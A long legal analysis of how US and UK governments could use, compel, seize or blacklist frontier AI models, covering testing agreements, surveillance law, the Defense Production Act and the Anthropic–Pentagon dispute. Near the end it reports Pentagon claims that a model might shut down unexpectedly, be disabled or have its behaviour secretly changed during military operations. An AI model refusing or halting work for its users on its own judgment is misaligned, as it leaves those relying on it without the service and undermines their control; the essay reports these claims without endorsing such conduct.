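A contract can directly limit how the government uses what testers learn. Executive Order 14409 calls for protections on use and nondisclosure but gives developers no right to them. A signed agreement could give developers that right, because the government has consented to be sued for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims.

The agreement would have to be a contract signed by an official with authority to bind the government, and a vague memorandum of understanding might not qualify. The court usually awards money rather than ordering an agency to stop doing something or delete a file. This is a problem for a testing agreement in which no money changes hands, because the government could argue that neither side expected to pay for a breach. A developer could address this by having the agreement state what the government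 owes if it uses the model for anything other than testing.

Companies have sometimes obtained remedies other than money. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a federal appeals court let a company seek an order to stop the Coast Guard from releasing technical data about its navigation equipment. The court heard the case because the company relied on the Trade Secrets Act as well as its contracts. A developer could not easily rely on the Act to stop secret use inside the NSA, because the Act does not prohibit use.

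Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a Civil War spy's contract because a trial would have exposed the secret work he had agreed to do. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies building a stealth aircraft argued that the government had withheld information they needed. The Court found that the issue could not be tried without revealing military secrets, and left both sides where they were when the lawsuit began.

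*Totten* does not necessarily apply to a testing agreement, which is not a contract for espionage. But a developer claiming that the NSA had used its test copy against a foreign network would have to prove it, and the evidence would be among the agency's most closely guarded secrets. Under the approach in *General Dynamics*, a judge might let the agency keep the model without compensating the developer. The contract would therefore be hardest to enforce against the misuse developers fear most, and much easier to enforce over something that happens in the open, such as an official passing test results to a competitor.

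### Section 702 and users' messages

Developers also hold their users' conversations, which are subject to very different laws. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies did not need a separate order for each target. They could not target Americans, but they collected Americans' messages with foreign targets.

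The law applied to "electronic communication service providers", including telephone companies, email services and remote computing services, which offer the public storage or processing over a network. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to send or store communications, and exempted businesses such as hotels and restaurants. It did so after the surveillance courts ruled that one company, whose name is still secret, fell outside the old definition. The Justice Department told senators that it would use the new wording only for that kind of provider, but the statute contains no such restriction.

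An AI company that runs a chatbot probably fell within the definition before 2024, because it processes and stores what people send it. The new wording makes this harder to dispute. Directives are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which AI companies have received one.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues for now. The law was due to expire on April 20, and Congress postponed the date twice, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Congress then failed to agree on a renewal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), directives already in effect continue until they expire, companies that obey them keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can still hold a company in contempt. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

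Existing court orders allow collection until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). It is less clear whether an AI company that had no directive in June could receive a new one before then. After March, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

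Congress could revive the law sooner. In November, supporters including Himes, who had called for early NSA access to AI models, were trying to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Guariglia objected in *EFF to Congress* (2026) to using any must-pass bill for this purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, a rival Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant for searches about Americans and narrow the definition of a provider. The choice between these bills could decide whether an AI company that only rents out computing equipment has to help.

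### Why Section 702 does not reach model weights

Section 702 can require a company to hand over a user's chats, but not the company's own model. A directive covers the information, facilities and help needed to collect a foreign target's communications. The model's weights are not communications, and an American developer cannot be the target. The case would be harder if a foreign target had customised a model and stored the result on the company's servers, because the government might treat the customisation as the target's stored data. Even then, the government would have no obvious claim to the underlying model.

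Messages collected under Section 702 also have more detailed legal protection than models that developers volunteer. Agencies that collect the messages must follow court-approved rules on whom they target, how they search the results and what they do with information about Americans. No comparable court reviews what the NSA does with a volunteered model.

### The British law on sharing with intelligence services

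In Britain, Parliament has expressly allowed each intelligence service to use most of the information it holds for purposes other than the one for which it was obtained. The rule is in section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, which applies to GCHQ, MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and, despite the Act's title, is not confined to terrorism.

- Anyone may disclose information to one of these services to help it carry out any of its functions.
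- Such a disclosure does not breach a duty of confidence or any other restriction on disclosure, "however imposed".
- A service that obtains information for one of its functions may use it for any of its others.

Even if the UK AI Security Institute promises a developer that it will keep test results confidential, an official can give them to GCHQ for one of GCHQ's functions without legally breaching that promise. The law does not require the official to share anything, so the institute can refuse. It also has a practical reason to refuse, because developers give it access voluntarily and could stop if they learned that it had shared their results.

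Section 20 preserves data protection law and the restrictions in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main law on interception and hacking by the state. Section 19 overrides restrictions on disclosure but not every promise a tester might make, so an undertaking to delete a model's weights after 30 days, or a promise by GCHQ itself to use a model only for testing, might survive. Copyright could also limit what the government does with a model. When someone gives the government a copyright work in the course of public business, the government may copy it for the purpose it was given for, or a related one that the owner could reasonably have expected, unless they have agreed otherwise. This permission does not cover unrelated purposes, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all.

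Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ's functions include monitoring and interfering with communications equipment, and advising on how to protect information. It may monitor and interfere only for national security, for Britain's economic well-being in relation to people abroad, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. GCHQ's director must ensure that the agency obtains and discloses only what it needs for its functions, though it may also disclose information for criminal proceedings. Because those functions include both attack and defence, the Act does not stop information from moving between them.

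There is a reasonable case for this freedom. If GCHQ's hackers discover while spying that a criminal group can break into hospitals, a purpose rule should not stop them from telling the defenders, who need such information quickly and often. Section 19 treats information that a company volunteered for a safety test the same way, though the argument is weaker there because the company could have kept it to itself.

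Britain's oversight bodies partly make up for its weak legal limits. IPCO's usual work on surveillance powers and secret vulnerabilities does not clearly cover a voluntary model test, but the prime minister can direct it to review other activities. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can also question the agencies in private.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints against the intelligence services, lets an organisation complain about what a service has done to it or its property without first proving that anything happened, and the tribunal can look at secret evidence itself. A developer would struggle to get this in the United States. If the tribunal upholds the complaint, it can award compensation and order the destruction of records. The developer would still need some reason to suspect misuse, and section 19 might make the use it complained about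 lawful.

### A test log in both countries

In the earlier example, a model finds a flaw in an email server during a test. The log records the tester's instructions, each step the model took, the flaw, and the name of the developer's engineer who helped set up the test.

Suppose an American developer gave the NSA the model, and the agency now holds the log. Under the manual, the engineer's name is protected information. The NSA can delete the name or take up to five years to decide whether it needs to keep it. Once it has done either, the manual probably places no limit on the rest of the log, because the model's brand name does not count as protected information. The flaw goes to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where officials decide whether to tell the maker of the email server about it. The steps the model took are neither personal information nor a flaw in someone's product, so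 neither set of rules governs them.

Those steps may be the most valuable part of the log. An NSA hacker could learn from them how to instruct this model, or another one, to find similar flaws elsewhere. The Trade Secrets Act would punish the hacker for giving the steps to a competitor but not for using them at work. If the testing agreement limits use to evaluation, using them this way breaches the agreement. Without such a clause, the developer has almost no legal grounds to object.

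Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute ran the test and kept the log. It could give GCHQ's cyber security centre a copy to help protect British email systems, and section 19 would override the institute's duty of confidence. The section also lets GCHQ use information across its functions, so colleagues who break into foreign networks could then use the same log. Data protection law would still apply to the engineer's name, and IPCO would oversee a decision to keep the flaw secret. The developer would have signed an agreement with a civilian institute and might never learn that GCHQ had the log.

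### Where purpose limitation exists

| Material | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Users' intercepted messages | Court-approved limits on targeting, searching and sharing under Section 702 | Warrants and limits on copying and disclosure under the Investigatory Powers Act |
| Names and personal details | Limits on keeping and sharing, but any authorised mission may justify both | Data protection law allows a new purpose only if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate, with exemptions for national security |
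| Test logs and technical details | Only an agreement that limits use | None between a service's functions, unless its own promise survives section 19 |
| Model weights | Only an agreement that limits use | An agreement, and possibly copyright |

A purpose limit is easier to apply to weights than to a test log. Weights are files, and an inspector can check which machines hold them and who has run them. But people who read a log also learn from it. Even if an agency deleted every copy on the day the test ended, a tester who later moved to an offensive team would still remember which instructions had worked.

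## Legal powers to compel access or take a model

Testing is voluntary in the United States and Britain, so a developer that distrusts the rules on test copies can refuse to supply one. A government that still wanted the model would need a legal power to compel the company to supply it, or to take it. American law gives the government strong powers to buy what a company already sells, but much weaker powers to make it build something new or hand over the weights. British law allows more in an emergency, and Parliament can change the law within a day.

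### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defence. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the Act's three remaining titles. Title III only lets the government offer companies loans, purchases and subsidies. The compulsory powers are in Titles I and VII.

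Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill a defence order before it serves anyone else. Agencies regularly do this, including for software. An AI developer short of computing capacity might have to run the Pentagon's queries first. Title I also gives the president much broader powers to require any capable company to accept a contract, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used this allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and has seldom used it since.

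A company that wilfully disobeys an order under Title I commits a crime. The maximum fine of $10,000 is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the maximum prison term of one year seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. The act protects a company from having to pay damages if obeying an order makes it break a contract with another customer.

Title VII lets officials demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony, either to administer the act or to study what industry could supply in a crisis. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their red-teaming results, who held the weights, and how the weights were protected, but it did not require them to hand over the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.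 A future president could use the same power to demand test results, whereas Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to take part voluntarily.

According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Title II of the original act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that title to expire in 1953. The government can still use the act to force a company to do business with it, but the act no longer includes a general power to seize the company's property.

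### Expiry on December 11, 2026

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress moved the expiry date from January to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then moved it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that this law took effect when the president signed it in early September.

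Title I and the information powers will lapse on December 11 unless Congress extends them again, but the protection from damages is permanent. The act also lapsed in October and November 2025. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that senators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. Congress could use that stopgap to extend the act, as it did with one in September.

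A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 and allow the president to use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by August the Senate had no matching bill. The restriction would make it harder to use Title I in an ordinary contract dispute, but not much harder, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

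### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth had told the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

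In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the government's legal power depends on what it demands. He considers two demands: that Anthropic supply Claude without the contractual limits, and that it retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. The same reasoning helps assess a demand for the weights.

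The government could most easily have defended a demand for faster access to the ordinary service, but Hegseth was not asking for that. Of the three demands that would have gone further, the first, for Claude without contractual limits, has the best legal basis. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the product and that it does not sell Claude without them to anyone. Under the regulations, a company can normally reject a defence order if the buyer refuses its regular terms of sale or wants something it does not supply, but the Commerce Department can override those exceptions.

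Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power gives the government a slight advantage here. It also helps the government that limits on use on the Pentagon's own systems depend on the contract alone, so removing them would require no engineering.

A model retrained to remove its safeguards looks much more like a new product. But the government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Some agencies also believe they can make companies accept contracts for things those companies do not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the act does not clearly support that claim.

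Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that it has given the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government can answer that the Defense Production Act exists to direct the economy, so Congress intended some compulsion. That answer works well for ordinary purchases but is less convincing when officials want to redesign a company's main product.

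Forced retraining also raises a free-speech objection. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people express views they reject. If training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance might compel Anthropic to speak. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this principle goes. The government could reply that a private version for soldiers expresses nothing on Anthropic's behalf. The objection is harder to apply to an order to drop a contract term, because dropping a term is harder to describe as speech.

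Apple faced a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts enforce their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, finding that the FBI was asking for a power Congress had chosen not to give. The Defense Production Act would give the Pentagon a stronger legal basis, because it expressly authorises compulsion.

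### A demand for the weights

A demand for the weights would differ from the other two because the weights already exist. Anthropic would not have to build anything, and the free-speech objection would have little force. The act defines "materials" to include technical information related to the use of a product, which might cover weights. Anthropic has put models on classified networks, so the government could describe a full copy as a new way of delivering something it already buys.

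The regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Anthropic sells access to its models, not the weights, so it could probably reject an order for the weights on this ground. A company can also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has never sold. This could protect an unreleased model that a developer uses only internally, unless the Commerce Department ordered otherwise.

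The major questions objection is particularly strong against an order to deliver the weights without conditions, because the order would give the government lasting control of the model, which looks a lot like the requisition power that Congress let expire. The legal case for such an order is therefore much weaker than the case for demanding Claude on different terms. It is hard to say whether it is weaker than the case for demanding retraining, because no court has ruled on either.

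In a 2021 article in *Health Affairs*, Rizvi, Ravinthiran and Kapczynski similarly argued that President Biden could use the allocation power to make Moderna share the technical knowledge behind its COVID-19 vaccine. The administration did not try, so courts never had to decide whether the act covers a company's most valuable secrets.

### The value of an untested threat

The Pentagon did not take the question to court in Anthropic's case either, and instead designated the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein pointed out that this label was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to use the act, because an order under it would have implied that Anthropic's technology was essential to national defence.

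If the government had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have obeyed under protest and immediately asked a court to suspend it, because resisting first would have risked prosecution. The threat of an order therefore has some force even when the law is doubtful, since a company must decide whether to comply before it knows whether the order is lawful. Rozenshtein reports that other leading developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had done so for classified work.

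Anthropic kept its limits and lost the contract, so the threat failed against a company that could afford to lose a customer. It might work better on a smaller developer or one that depends on government sales.

### Youngstown and the limits on seizure

A president who wanted to take over a developer could try to claim the power directly from the Constitution. President Truman claimed such a power in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike that he feared would cut off weapons for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize companies in labour disputes.

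The Defense Production Act included a requisition power at the time, but the government had not followed the procedures for using it because it considered them too slow for the crisis. The Act no longer includes that power, so a president today could not use it.

Lawyers usually apply the case through Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president has the most power when acting with Congress's approval and the least when acting against its will, with a "zone of twilight" in between where Congress has been silent. A developer would argue that Congress rejected seizures of this kind when it dropped the requisition power. The government would answer that letting a power expire is different from prohibiting it. Even if a court agreed, the president would still need a power of his own to justify the seizure, and Truman's claim of wartime need failed.

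Some older seizure powers remain. A 1948 provision of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant or other facility, in return for fair payment, if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It covers "articles or materials", and Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind. Applying it to an AI company would raise many of the same doubts as using the Defense Production Act.

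### Paying for a model

Even if the government had a valid power of seizure, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would require it to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, for private property taken for public use. For a whole company, this could be enormous. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that investors were discussing trillion-dollar valuations for the two companies in June 2026.

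The price of a copied model is harder to determine, because the developer still has the original. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. The EPA could use some of this data to consider competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, but that whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the rules in force when it submitted the data.

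- Before October 1972, the law did not promise confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and no claim.
- From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect it. Using or disclosing that data in breach of the promise could be a taking.
- From October 1978, the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto chose to submit data on those terms in return for the right to sell its products, so it again had no claim.

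The case suggests that a developer's takings claim would depend on the terms under which it volunteers for testing. If the framework under Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA keep a model or use it for other work, a developer that knowingly agrees will struggle to claim a taking. If the framework guarantees that the model will be used only for testing, the developer is closer to Monsanto's position in the middle period. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which applies.

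A later case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), helps developers. The government argued that it could take part of farmers' raisin crops because the farmers had chosen to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. Developers do not now need a federal licence to release a model, so they could argue that they, too, are selling an ordinary product. This argument would be weaker if Congress made testing a condition of release.

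Secret use inside an agency might cause little financial loss. Monsanto mainly complained that its data would help competitors, whereas a copy that stayed at the NSA would leave Anthropic's business largely intact. The loss would be much larger if the agency gave the copy to a rival contractor or someone stole it. In either case, the remedy under *Monsanto* is money rather than an order to stop, because the Court found that an owner who can sue for compensation normally cannot block the taking.

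### Protected works and foreign interests

A separate statute, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot get an order to stop the use. The same applies when the government authorises a contractor to use the invention or work on its behalf.

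This law would help the government use a model it already had, but it does not require anyone to hand one over. It also does not cover trade secrets, which are the main legal protection for weights. Copyright may not protect weights, because an automated process produces them and American copyright requires a human author. If copyright does protect them, an agency that kept a test copy might have to pay for using it, but the owner could not use copyright law to make the agency stop.

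The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president broad powers once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then investigate, block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". He could use the act to stop an American developer from serving certain foreign customers. In January 2021 Trump invoked it in an order meant to make cloud-computing companies identify their foreign customers.

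IEEPA is poorly suited to taking an American company's model. It lets the president freeze property much more easily than confiscate it, which he can do only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only to foreigners involved. The act covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", a phrase courts have interpreted broadly. Several American developers have foreign investors, so the government might argue that the act applies to them. That argument could support restricting transactions, but a foreign shareholder's stake would not give the government a right to the weights. The Supreme Court also struck down emergency tariffs imposed under IEEPA, which makes an ambitious new use of the act riskier.

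### British compulsory powers

Britain's broadest power is in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to national security. Ministers must also show that the need is urgent and that existing laws are not enough.

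A model that was helping attackers shut down hospitals or power stations could meet this test, but GCHQ's wish for a better hacking tool would not. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days at most, though ministers can make new ones. Those limits work better for a requisitioned lorry than for a copied model, because the copy would still exist after the regulations expired. Britain did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

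The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers send secret notices to telecommunications operators, a term broad enough to include many online services. A technical capability notice requires an operator to be able to help with surveillance, for example by removing encryption it has applied. Britain reportedly sent one to Apple in January 2025 to get access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users in response. Such a notice could help the government read people's conversations with a chatbot, but it does not require the company to hand over the chatbot's weights.

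A national security notice may be more relevant to appropriation. It can require an operator to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence service work more securely or effectively. If a developer counts as an operator, a minister could try to use a notice to make it give GCHQ access to a model, though this would be a very ambitious use of a law about communications. An independent judicial commissioner would have to approve the notice as necessary and proportionate. Recipients must keep notices secret, so the public might never learn of it. British courts can enforce a notice only against someone in the United Kingdom, which would limit its use against American developers.

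The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review, block or reverse takeovers and asset transfers that threaten national security. Buyers of companies in sensitive parts of the AI industry must notify the government. The act counts software, algorithms and trade secrets as assets, so a deal to license a model's weights could qualify. The first deal ministers blocked, in July 2022, would have licensed the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. But the act applies only to deals, so the government cannot use it to demand the weights of a developer that is not selling anything. It also does not cover deals completed before November 12, 2020, such as Google's 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind.

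Parliament could also pass a new law. In April 2025 it met on a Saturday and, in one day, passed an act that let ministers take control of steelworks, to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so no equivalent of *Youngstown* could stop such a law. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, but the court that enforces it has given governments wide discretion. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), it accepted that owners of nationalised shipbuilding and aircraft companies could receive less than the full market value.

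Britain's legal powers are limited in practice because the leading American developers keep most of their staff and computers elsewhere. Parliament could order them to hand over model weights, but a company with nothing essential in Britain could refuse and stop selling there.

### The bill that mentions nationalisation

An American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a new Department of Energy testing programme before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have to provide information on request, including training data, code and weights. Those that broke the rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, a hundred times the maximum fine under Title I of the Defense Production Act.

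The bill would require the programme to develop options for government oversight in case AI far beyond human ability seems likely to arise. It names nationalisation as one possibility, as critics have reported, but Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company.

The power to demand weights would have a more immediate effect, because developers could no longer prevent copying by keeping the weights to themselves. Under *Monsanto*, they would also have a weaker claim to compensation, because they would submit the weights under published rules in return for permission to release a model. The bill has not become law and will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

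### The case for nationalisation

People use "nationalisation" for anything from a minority shareholding to full state ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government could gradually gain much of the same control without owning shares, through contracts, security rules and restrictions on release.

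Some supporters of confiscation think AI is too dangerous to leave in private hands. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants the public to take it from its owners without compensation. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act. The current act would not allow this because it gives the government no general power to seize property, and the Fifth Amendment would require payment. A government can sometimes ban or destroy dangerous property without paying the owner, but Ackerman wants the state to take over the companies.

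Others worry about foreign spies. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that private laboratories could not protect the most powerful models from China and that the government would have to take charge of developing them. This argument has grown stronger as models have become better at hacking. But governments lose secrets too, as the Shadow Brokers' leak showed, and putting all the best models under one authority would give thieves a single target.

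Another argument is about money. According to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. The paper also cites reports that senior Trump officials had discussed shareholdings or profit-sharing with developers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, quotes Trump calling a "partnership" with the companies "a beautiful thing". A minority shareholding would let taxpayers share in the profits without giving the NSA a copy of any model, but owning half the shares would give the government much more influence over what a company does with its models.

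Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, make the most detailed proposal. They would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies failed in the financial markets. Research would move to public laboratories under congressional oversight, and public utilities would run the computers. They expect this to make models more open and responsive to the public, and to save the resources that companies now spend on competing training runs. Their plan also avoids the largest legal problem, because the government could buy a failed company's assets without forcing anyone to sell.

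### The case against nationalisation

In his R Street Institute article, Adam Thierer argues that state ownership would replace competition with political decisions about which companies and technologies deserve support. He objects to government shareholdings for the same reason, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for accepting government stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

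Foreign competition makes Thierer's concern more serious. In *The national security case for public AI*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator argues that public AI would increase innovation, citing the government's long record of funding breakthroughs. In notes with the same title, Lockwood doubts that the industry would move faster with the government involved and points out that foreign companies could overtake it. Public research funding has produced important technologies, but that does not mean the government should own the companies that develop them.

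Nationalisation might also fail to capture what makes a developer valuable. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* draws attention to tacit knowledge, the skills people have not written down. The government could take the weights and computers and still lose the researchers who know how to make the next model. Schneier and Sanders would cut pay to civil service levels and let dissatisfied staff leave. That is easier to defend if the private industry has collapsed, as they assume, than if competitors are still hiring.

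The objection to nationalisation most relevant to intelligence agencies is that it would remove a check on them. Thierer warns of dangers to speech and freedom. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a private company could refuse to let the military use its model for mass surveillance, whereas the head of a state laboratory who refused could lose the job. The government would also be testing its own product, and officials might be reluctant to report dangers that would embarrass colleagues or delay a military project.

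Supporters can fairly answer that nobody elected Anthropic's executives either, and that those executives might drop their limits when the company needs money. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to the Pentagon or a company. Congress could do that while leaving developers private, and courts could then enforce those rules against both the government and the companies.

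## Blacklisting and export orders as means of control

A government can also control a model without taking a copy of its weights, by deciding who may buy or use it. The Trump administration did this to Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes its products from defence contracts. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone.

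### The dispute over two contract limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had their own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms of use permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and both limits were purely contractual.

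In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing Claude's use on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

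The Pentagon mainly objected to a private company having a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's approval during an attack. Michael also claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

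At the February meeting where Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, he also threatened to blacklist Anthropic. The company still refused his terms. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Both men allowed up to six months for a transition. Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time. The government was therefore demanding continued supply from a company it was about to call a security risk.

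### What the California court decided

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 and based it on two laws. The first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security computer systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in California.

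The California judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or prevent it from choosing another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction.

Lin gave her final judgment on August 27, and Anthropic won on nearly everything:

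- The government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public.
- It had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand.
- The designation did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Officials had also skipped required steps and given reasons that the evidence contradicted.
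- Nine departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, had unlawfully ended their use of Anthropic's products.

She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she entered judgment for some agencies that had taken only interim steps or had not acted.

The government's own documents damaged its case. Its only justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on that memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government also stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already on military systems, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

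The Pentagon insisted that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had accepted the two limits for two years and given the company a high-level security clearance during that time.

### What the appeals court decided

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

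On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

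The judges disagreed mainly about the meaning of "supply chain risk". The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The fullest summary of the ruling, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), comes from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. It says the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. A company that openly limits what its product may do could therefore count as a risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

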